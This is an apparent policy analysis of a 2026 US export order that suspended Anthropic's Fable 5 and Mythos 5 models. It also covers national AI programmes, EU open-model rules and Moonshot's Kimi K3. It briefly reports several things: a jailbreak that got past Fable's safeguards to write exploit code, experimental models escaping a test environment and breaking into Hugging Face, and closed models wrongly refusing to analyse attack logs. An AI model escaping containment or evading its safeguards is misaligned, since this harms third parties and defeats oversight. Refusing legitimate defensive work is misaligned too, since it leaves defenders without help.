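At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports, and it takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally need. The Commerce Department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*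 (2026). This one required a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order made no exception for allies. It also covered foreigners inside the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's engineers. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

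*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who compared the order with the encryption controls of the 1990s and noted that such efforts had generally failed. But users of the encryption program PGP had their own copies, which a letter to its creator, Phil Zimmermann, could not have disabled. Fable's users could reach the model only through Anthropic, so a single letter to the company could cut them all off in an evening.

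Two weeks later, Lutnick restored some foreigners' access to Mythos 5. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply the model to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to revise the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

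On 30 June the Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, with their foreign staff |
| 1 July | General public, worldwide | Approved US organisations; Anthropic still negotiating for foreign partners |

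The episode ended on 30 June for the general public, the date most accounts give, but foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 (last row). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company was still coordinating with the government on which partners to readmit.

In return for the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that substantially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials about serious ways round its safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for testing. While the order was in force, HSF Kramer reports, the company also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. This change could matter more to foreigners than any of the promises. The June order also cut off American customers, who complained. If Anthropic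 can identify its foreign users next time, a similar order might apply only to them, and the government would find it much easier to keep in place.

### What the government feared

Lutnick did not specify the danger in his letter. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" the model, meaning bypass its safeguards with cleverly worded requests. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

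David Sacks, who had until recently been the White House's AI adviser, gave a more alarming version, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyberweapon. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sacks also said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

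Anthropic described the same evidence very differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said officials had described the problem only verbally, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

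Anthropic later tested this claim by giving other models the same tasks Amazon's researchers had given Fable 5. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

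If those results are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from China. This is the foreign-availability argument from the encryption debate. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same capability, and whether the Commerce Department had tested them to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

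The government has a reasonable answer, though it has not given it publicly. Anthropic tested the output of one jailbreak, but officials may have worried about what the next one would produce. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. The company also says that perfect safeguards are probably impossible and that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of abilities. A cautious official could conclude from this that one successful bypass in the first three days was a bad sign.

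Anthropic made a fairly modest change to get the order lifted. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and says this now blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the Department because Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Neither CAISI's evaluation nor Amazon's report is public, so outsiders cannot settle who was right.

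Before the order, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February the president had told federal agencies to stop using them. Some observers saw the export order as further punishment. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. The motive is unproven, but the uncertainty is itself a problem for foreign ministries, because a dispute between a supplier and the US government is much harder to plan for than the withdrawal of a dangerous product.

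### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence for any covered item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for the order, which applied equally to users with no evident link to those services, such as a hospital in Norway.

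Both powers depend on something being exported. When a user in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text comes back. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export law deals with separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. That law is a poor fit for a service that anyone can use at any time.

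Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be controlling. The weights are the easiest case because they are plainly technology. But ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, and Anthropic presumably needed some of those engineers to fix the safeguards.

Some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology, which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. That would justify blocking those particular answers. It would be a poor reason to block every answer, including help with a wedding speech, unless the safeguards were so weak that no narrower measure would work. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention their answers.

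The remaining option was to treat access itself as an export, which required the Department to contradict its earlier advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and replies as a release of the model.

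The essay also considers the government's best counter-argument, distillation. A foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. Enough access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay responds with an analogy to object code. A skilled person can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to a program's source code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The analogy is a good reply for foreigners in the United States but a weaker one for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country does count as an export. For users abroad, the Department's old opinions are the stronger objection.

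In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Department extend existing controls to remote use of an item if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate sponsors said that current law "does not explicitly address" remote access, and Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought the Department lacked the power. The bill doesn't prove this, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt. Together with the three opinions, however, it makes the claim over hosted access look weak, though the claim over foreign employees who handle the weights is much stronger.

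The Harvard essay says the Department could not easily have used its control list instead, because it had rescinded the 2025 rule on model weights. The rule's entry was in fact still on the list, but it did not cover access to hosted models.

The Department can't restrict open weights this way, whether or not hosted access counts as an export, because it can send such a letter only about items that the export regulations cover, and those exclude published technology. If hosted access is an export, the Department has the most control over hosted models, even though their users never receive the weights, and none over open-weight models. If it isn't, export law hardly restricts foreign use of AI models at all. In both cases, a foreign buyer who reads the rules carefully has a reason to prefer open weights.

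Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, asked a court to decide. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who could no longer do their jobs. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond the export statute and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) says it described as integral to building and running its platform. (Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it disappeared, so this probably needs a pinch of salt.)

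Anthropic negotiated instead of joining the suit, and its model was available again eight days after Legion filed. That gave Legion most of what it wanted in practice, and the case was no longer urgent. There seems to be no public report of a ruling, so the Department's reading of the law remains untested.

Kessler stood by the order in testimony in July. Asked what would make the next company cooperate with voluntary testing, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order beforehand, and said that no such review was necessary.

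### What allies said and did

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was the first leader to react. Two days after the order, he said the situation with Mythos and Fable was what could happen when countries relied too much on certain models, and that "it is never a good idea to have one option". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) sets this beside a remark by Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, about avoiding "risky dependencies" on a single company or country. But Virkkunen was presenting an EU sovereignty plan that the Commission had launched at the beginning of June, before Fable 5 was released. The order therefore can't have caused the plan, though it may have helped the plan win support.

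Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, instead called for the United States and the EU to be strong partners in AI and said both would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. In her statement, reproduced in Tech Diplomacy Now's *Frontier AI Access Restrictions Become a Global Policy Issue* (2026), she was asking for access to be restored, and she didn't mention weights. This fits what the Commission had been doing since April.

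The recorded actions from those weeks are smaller than the statements:

- EU cybersecurity officials met Anthropic.
- Allied governments asked how the restrictions would apply to their citizens, researchers and companies.
- The American bank JPMorgan cut off its Hong Kong staff's access to Anthropic's models.
- Other multinationals began to review who in which country could use what.

None of this involved a budget, a contract or a change of supplier. JPMorgan even removed access from more people to stay safely within American law. Britain's AISI lost access to the models while testing them and had no substitute, because its job was to test those specific models.

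Later accounts are vague. In October the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) said that the cut-off had "reportedly renewed efforts in other countries" to rely less on American technology, but it named no purchase or sum. Procurement is slow, and some spending decisions prompted by the June order may not have been visible by then. None of these accounts gives figures for the use of open-weight models before and after the order, so the most direct test of whether a cut-off drives governments to open weights is still missing. It would help to have records of public bodies that dropped a hosted Claude model that summer, including what they replaced it with and why. Download counts would not be enough, because a good new release can raise them by itself.

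### How much the interruption mattered

There is a reasonable case for not making much of the order. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so users abroad can have built little on it that could not run on Opus 4.8, which remained available. The government backed down in 18 days. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to give the administration second thoughts. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that turning to Chinese AI would replace dependence on the United States with a deeper dependence on China. It expects Europe to bargain for firmer access rights within the American system, while building its own capacity wherever a cut-off would be intolerable.

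People who found the episode frightening worried less about those 18 days than about a repeat. The research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again. Washington had acted without warning, in a letter that gave no details, and had treated Britain and Canada the same as China. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found this especially strange from a government that was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. The administration has not promised that it won't do the same to an older model that a health service or tax office already depends on, and no court has ruled that it can't.

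This second argument is the stronger reason to have a fallback, but a weaker reason to want open weights at the frontier. A ministry with a downloaded model on its own servers could have kept using it through June, and Leicht thought Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some purposes, especially when the weights were open. But a ministry that wanted Mythos to defend its networks would have found nothing comparable to download. The disconnected installations that American cloud companies sell would have helped only partly, because an order like Lutnick's would have prevented foreign customers from receiving the new model.

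There is also no good evidence that foreign complaints got the order lifted. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic's progress and its safeguards. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That would give foreign customers some influence, but only as customers. If anything, the tighter restriction on closed models in June gave governments a new reason to want open ones, which is the reverse of the pressure usually feared.

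Some foreigners may have lost more than 18 days of access. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners without first giving it to AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in April. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that some people saw this as Anthropic falling into line with the administration. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, which may have been unrelated to the order.

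## National AI programmes and the models they are built on

Foreign governments responded to the June 2026 order mostly with statements, but what they build and buy is better evidence of what they want. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 51 of these in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The surge began well before Washington cut off anyone's access, and the figures end too soon after the order to show any response to it.

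Most national AI projects are data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give local researchers time on them. Such infrastructure made up 80 percent of new projects in early 2026, while CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classifies only about a third of all projects as efforts to develop or adapt a model. Buying chips does not commit a country to open or closed weights, because a government data centre can run a national model, a foreign open-weight model or, if the supplier agrees, a closed one.

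Governments that want a particular model can train one from scratch, adapt foreign open weights, or host a closed foreign model in a domestic data centre.

| Programme | Approach | Size | Public support | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Trained from scratch | 8 and 70 billion weights | Time on the national supercomputer | Over four million downloads, well below the frontier |
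| National model competition (South Korea) | Trained from scratch | 519 billion weights in one early entry | Chips worth about $90 million for half a year | Best entry ranked tenth in the world, but officials eliminated it |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Mostly adapts Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Several versions, up to 70 billion weights | Part of a S$70 million programme | Specialises in Southeast Asian languages |
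| PLLuM (Poland) | Adapts Mistral's models and Llama | 8 to 70 billion weights | About 14.5 million zloty at first (roughly $4 million) | Specialises in Polish and public administration |
| OpenAI for Countries | Hosts or customises a closed model | Not public | Varies by country | 18 initiatives by June 2026 |

### Training from scratch

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so others can check what went into the model and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that after a year Apertus had found users but was still weak on key tasks.

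The canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents in-house. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Fine-tuning for the task gives a model an advantage in such a comparison, but it also gave the canton the good translation model it needed and could keep.

Apertus is fairly typical in size. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in the index have fewer than 70 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion. CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models in the index lag far behind the frontier.

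In June 2025, South Korea's government launched a competition to build a national model that would reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five teams entered. The science ministry eliminates some at each stage and lends chips to those that remain. SK Telecom trained its early entry, A.X K1, for 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia processors and published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially.

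In August 2026 the ministry cut the field to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. It eliminated another startup, Motif, whose model had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. Motif scored 47, tenth in the world and the highest outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points in the ministry's evaluation, experts and users awarded the rest, and officials said Motif had done less well on usability.

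Motif objected to its elimination and asked for the detailed scores, according to Lee (2026) in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Even with fair marking, the ministry's contest design allowed a more capable model to lose to one that Korean companies and offices would find easier to use. The ministry then valued six months' use of chips for the three remaining teams at about 40 billion won per team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026).

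By October the government was admitting that the 95 percent target had become harder to reach, particularly since Claude Mythos appeared. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the competition now aimed to bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes a second, much larger project alongside the competition, starting in March 2027. Bae justified the second project partly by the threat of cyberattacks.

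The new project would receive 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, which participating companies would have to match. Most of the public money, 3.9 trillion won, would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and the rest would buy training data. The deputy minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the government had faced a choice between a mid-tier model and one that could compete with the world's best. But *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) names the leading Chinese open models as the rivals to match.

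Both Korean projects therefore measure themselves against models that anyone can download. If the new project succeeds, Korea will have spent billions of dollars on a model roughly as capable as one available for free. That makes little sense as a way to get the capability itself, but it can still be worthwhile for a country that distrusts the free model's origin, wants engineers who know how to train such a model, or expects free releases to stop.

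### Adapting foreign weights

Adapting a foreign company's open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, because the company has already paid for most of the training. Developers continue training the model on text in the local language, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers.

Poland's PLLuM programme built a family of models partly on those of the French company Mistral and partly on Meta's Llama, for about the price of a small office building. In Singapore, the government-funded organisation AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. It built later versions on Llama, Google's Gemma and, from late 2025, Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

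Singapore's record shows that open weights tie a country only weakly to a supplier. The local training data, tests and engineers' experience carry over to the next base model, and no contract prevents a switch. A ministry that has built its services around one company's hosted model would probably find it harder to leave.

Political alignment has not much restricted governments' choice of base model either. In September 2025 the United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. Chavez (2026) points out in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that the release came only months after the Emirates and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a huge joint data centre project.

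National programmes that adapt an open-weight model cannot control whether its developer will release another. Meta did not publish the weights of its 2026 model Muse Spark, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that in its current form it was "not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's own high-risk threshold for chemical and biological dangers. According to Chavez, Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. A country that already has Llama or Qwen can keep using it, but its national model would gradually fall behind without new releases. Meta can also restrict who may use the weights it does publish. Its licence for Llama 4 does not let people or companies based in the European Union build on those models.

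### Which base models the projects use

Chavez, who co-wrote the CNAS index, analysed its 50 language-model projects as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed how they had built their models, 17 had trained from scratch, 19 had adapted open weights and 4 had done both. The 23 projects that used a foreign base named 36 uses of one, because some had adapted several:

| Base model | Developer | Uses, January 2026 |
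|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI (United States) | 3 |

Whisper turns speech into text, so it hardly competes with the other models. By June, CNAS counted 14 projects built on Llama among the 25 that disclosed a base model. The number was the same as six months earlier, which suggests that Llama's lead comes mainly from older projects. Qwen was now also used in Egypt, and Chinese models were the base for projects in six countries, including Kazakhstan, whose AlemLLM reportedly builds on an unpublished model from the company 01.AI.

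The newer European projects tended to train models from scratch rather than build on those of Europe's own supplier, Mistral. No new project in the index chose Mistral as its base between February 2025, when Poland announced PLLuM, and the end of that year, although European politicians talked about AI sovereignty throughout.

These figures are good enough to show that national projects rely heavily on a few foreign developers, most of them American, but they are much less reliable as market shares. Only 25 of about 63 model projects have a known base. Llama's confirmed share is 56 percent of those 25, but 22 percent of all the projects, which include those that trained from scratch or did not disclose a base. CNAS also says that from-scratch models make up about 40 percent of model projects, but its own count is 21 out of 63, or a third.

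The dates can also mislead. Chavez lists SEA-LION as the only project with a Qwen base before 2025 because it began in 2023, but it adopted Qwen in 2025. Every project counts once, whatever its size, so a modest fine-tuning effort weighs as much as Korea's competition. Under the methodology of CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a model project with a published budget needs only $250,000 of public money to qualify. CNAS also decides borderline cases by judgement and does not publish its certainty ratings.

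CNAS excludes from its index contracts that mainly buy ready-made access to commercial AI, even when the supplier has fine-tuned the model for the customer. The index would therefore count a health ministry that fine-tunes Llama but not one that pays for ChatGPT. This is the biggest problem with using the index to judge whether governments want open weights. It omits most of the governments that chose hosted access, so it can't show that governments prefer open weights.

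States add to the supply of open weights. As of January, 43 of the 50 language-model projects had released their weights or promised to. Chavez found only three that were clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam. Publishing these models adds little to the danger from open weights because they are well behind the frontier, but it gives their governments a reason to oppose any rule that would cover them.

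### Closed models on home soil

Through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI adapts its products for partner governments. The governments do not own the models, but the programme often includes data centres that can run them inside the country. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 initiatives under the programme as of June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and six dealt only with education. A country that is short of money can offer something else for access. Iceland, they report, provided high-quality Icelandic data.

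The main finding of a July 2026 paper is that the sovereignty products of the big American companies "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. The Stargate data centres, for example, seem likely to serve only OpenAI's models. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is staffed by EU residents and separate from the company's other systems, but Amazon still owns it. Nvidia promises customers the most ownership, offering complete data centres, training software and its own open-weight models. But a customer that accepts the whole package would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to another chipmaker.

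Smaller national suppliers also mostly depend on American chips, cloud partnerships or base models. A signed partnership does not guarantee a data centre. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, which the British government had been counting on.

Meinhardt and colleagues worked from public announcements and company documents, so they can say more about what the companies promise than about what the contracts allow a customer to do in a dispute. They covered only the flagship programmes of five large companies, plus a selection of smaller ones. One of the four authors is a consultant to Google.

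The finding is convincing, but it groups together very different kinds of dependence. A supplier or its government can cut off a hosted model in an evening, as happened to Anthropic's customers. If the US government banned the sale of Nvidia chips to a country, the chips already there would keep working for years. A government that depends on a chipmaker instead of a hosted model therefore gains time to look for alternatives, which is most of what it needs if supply is suddenly cut off.

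Sales suggest that hosted products satisfy many buyers. Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on sovereign clouds would rise by 35.6 percent in 2026, CIO Dive reported. But a sale does not show that the buyer feels secure, and several governments hedge. The Emirates have both Stargate and a $3.5 billion Abu Dhabi government cloud from the American company Oracle, as well as a national model based on Qwen. India's government backs a 105-billion-parameter model from the local company Sarvam while its own platforms stay on Amazon's cloud, according to Sacra's investment research report *$100B sovereign AI boom*. Governments seem to buy hosted access for their current work and keep open or national models in case they lose that access.

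### When a government needs the best model

Most of the uses that national programmes advertise, such as translation, answering citizens' questions and handling documents in a neglected language, do not need a frontier model. A government can accept a model that is a year or two old for these uses in return for privacy and control. Governments would still want open weights for these programmes if a rule kept the newest and most dangerous models closed.

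National security is the clearest exception. Korea's ministry created its frontier project because it did not think the existing competition could meet that need. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, quoted by Lee, doubts that the two projects can coexist for long and expects companies and public institutions to use a Korean frontier model, once one exists, instead of the weaker national one. Similarly, if officials can get a much better model through an American API, a sovereign model may have few users except where the law requires it.

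The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants governments to buy more from European open-weight developers. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* nonetheless makes a similar concession, warning the European Commission that "governments often need the best available technology, not the best open technology." It estimates that Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and cost more to use. CFG therefore opposes a general requirement to buy open models, and would favour such models only where control matters most, as in cybersecurity and public services.

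Cybersecurity also provides the best example of a closed model failing a user who still had access to it. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight developer Reflection, uses the incident to argue for openness in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). A closed-model company could solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer refusals, but a government would then depend on that company to verify it quickly during an attack.

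A state that needs a frontier model for its own security must have a copy of the weights and the right to use them, but it has no obvious need for the public to have them. If Korea's project produces a model that is very good at finding software flaws, the ministry may want to keep the weights from the public, just as Anthropic limited Mythos to selected customers. Demand for open weights and demand for sovereign weights coincide mainly because publication is currently the easiest way for a foreign government to get a copy.

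### What the European Union exempts

The European Union is a good test case for whether governments that want open-weight models also exempt them from safety rules. It funds open models such as OpenEuroLLM and plans a European frontier model. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes an exemption for open-source models.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the first two requirements. The licence must let people use, change and pass on the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if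 it forbids commercial use or imposes extra conditions on companies with many users. Llama's licence imposes such conditions, so the most popular base for national projects is open-weight but not open-source under the Act.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is not capable enough to pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

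| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for other companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The bottom row matters most. Under these rules, open models above the threshold have all the safety duties, and no model below it has any, whether open or closed. The exemption therefore spares open-source developers only some paperwork. This is nearly the opposite of the American rule of January 2025, which did not restrict open weights however capable they were.

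Most national models are below the European threshold of 10^25 training operations. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, its training took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. SK Telecom's A.X K1 is bigger but uses only 33 billion of its weights at a time, so training it on 10 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10^24. Korea's frontier project would pass the threshold in under twelve days if each of its 10,000 new chips managed a cautious 10^15 useful operations a second.

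The EU AI Act places even less of a burden on programmes that adapt foreign weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning rarely uses close to that much. Some developers advertise their compliance. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* describes Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements".

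The safety duties are weaker for open models in practice than on paper. The Act does not forbid developers to publish a systemic-risk model after testing it. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those who disobey, but an order cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. The code of practice that many developers follow to show compliance also exempts a model from its security measures against theft if the weights of a more capable model are already public, which works like the rising floor in the American rule. An open release in China can therefore relax the security duties of a company selling a closed model in the EU, although the company must still test for risks and reduce them.

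France, Germany and Italy opposed this position during the EU's negotiations. In November 2023, weeks before the final agreement on the Act, they proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a domestic developer of language models to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The three governments' argument concerned European companies' ability to compete and did not depend on a fear of being cut off. They won lighter rules for smaller models, but not for the most powerful ones.

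Few of the open models the EU pays for are large enough for their developers to have safety duties, so it has had little reason so far to regret supporting them. Even supporters of European open weights want such duties. CFG proposes requiring developers to provide more evidence of safety before publishing more capable models, and limiting access to the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers. The pressure on these restrictions would be greater if a European company developed a frontier model for open release, ministries across the continent wanted it, and safety tests indicated that its weights should not be released.

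## Kimi K3 and the US exemption of open models from testing

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3, a near-frontier open model, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Between those dates, senior American officials accused the company of stealing technology and threatened it with sanctions. Yet the White House left open models out of its framework for testing powerful models, which it finished in early August.

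### How good Kimi K3 was

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot says makes it the first open-source model of roughly three trillion, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Its licence lets people download, change, fine-tune and run it. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so just holding it in memory would take six processors, even if each had 288 gigabytes. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that hardware, but a ministry could.

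Independent rankings put K3 close to the best closed models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that it came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on an index from Vals AI and first on the Frontend Code Arena, but Moonshot itself said K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says independent measures place it within one generation of the American frontier.

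None of these rankings specifically measured hacking, the ability that worried Washington most. AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, but this may not apply to K3, because the open models it tested dated from April and Uren thinks K3 was a significant advance on them. Cybersecurity researchers reported that K3 had escaped from a test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

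### Threats against the developers

The US government was already considering action against Chinese AI developers before K3 appeared. Its usual tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. By mid-June a panel from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

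K3 revived the idea. In a post on X, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of having "accessed GB300s in Thailand" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). GB300s are advanced Nvidia chips that American companies may not sell to Chinese ones. In the same post, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on its answers, and of switching between ways of reaching the model to avoid detection. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

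Kratsios said only that Moonshot had likely trained its models on the chips, and Stan reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with him. Distillation probably explains only part of K3's ability. Dean Ball did not think it could explain away K3's performance, even though he was by then at OpenAI, which had good reason to complain about distillation. Fable 5 had also been on general sale for only about 18 days, interrupted by the June order, when Moonshot announced K3. That might be long enough to copy some skills late in training, but hardly long enough to build a model of this size.

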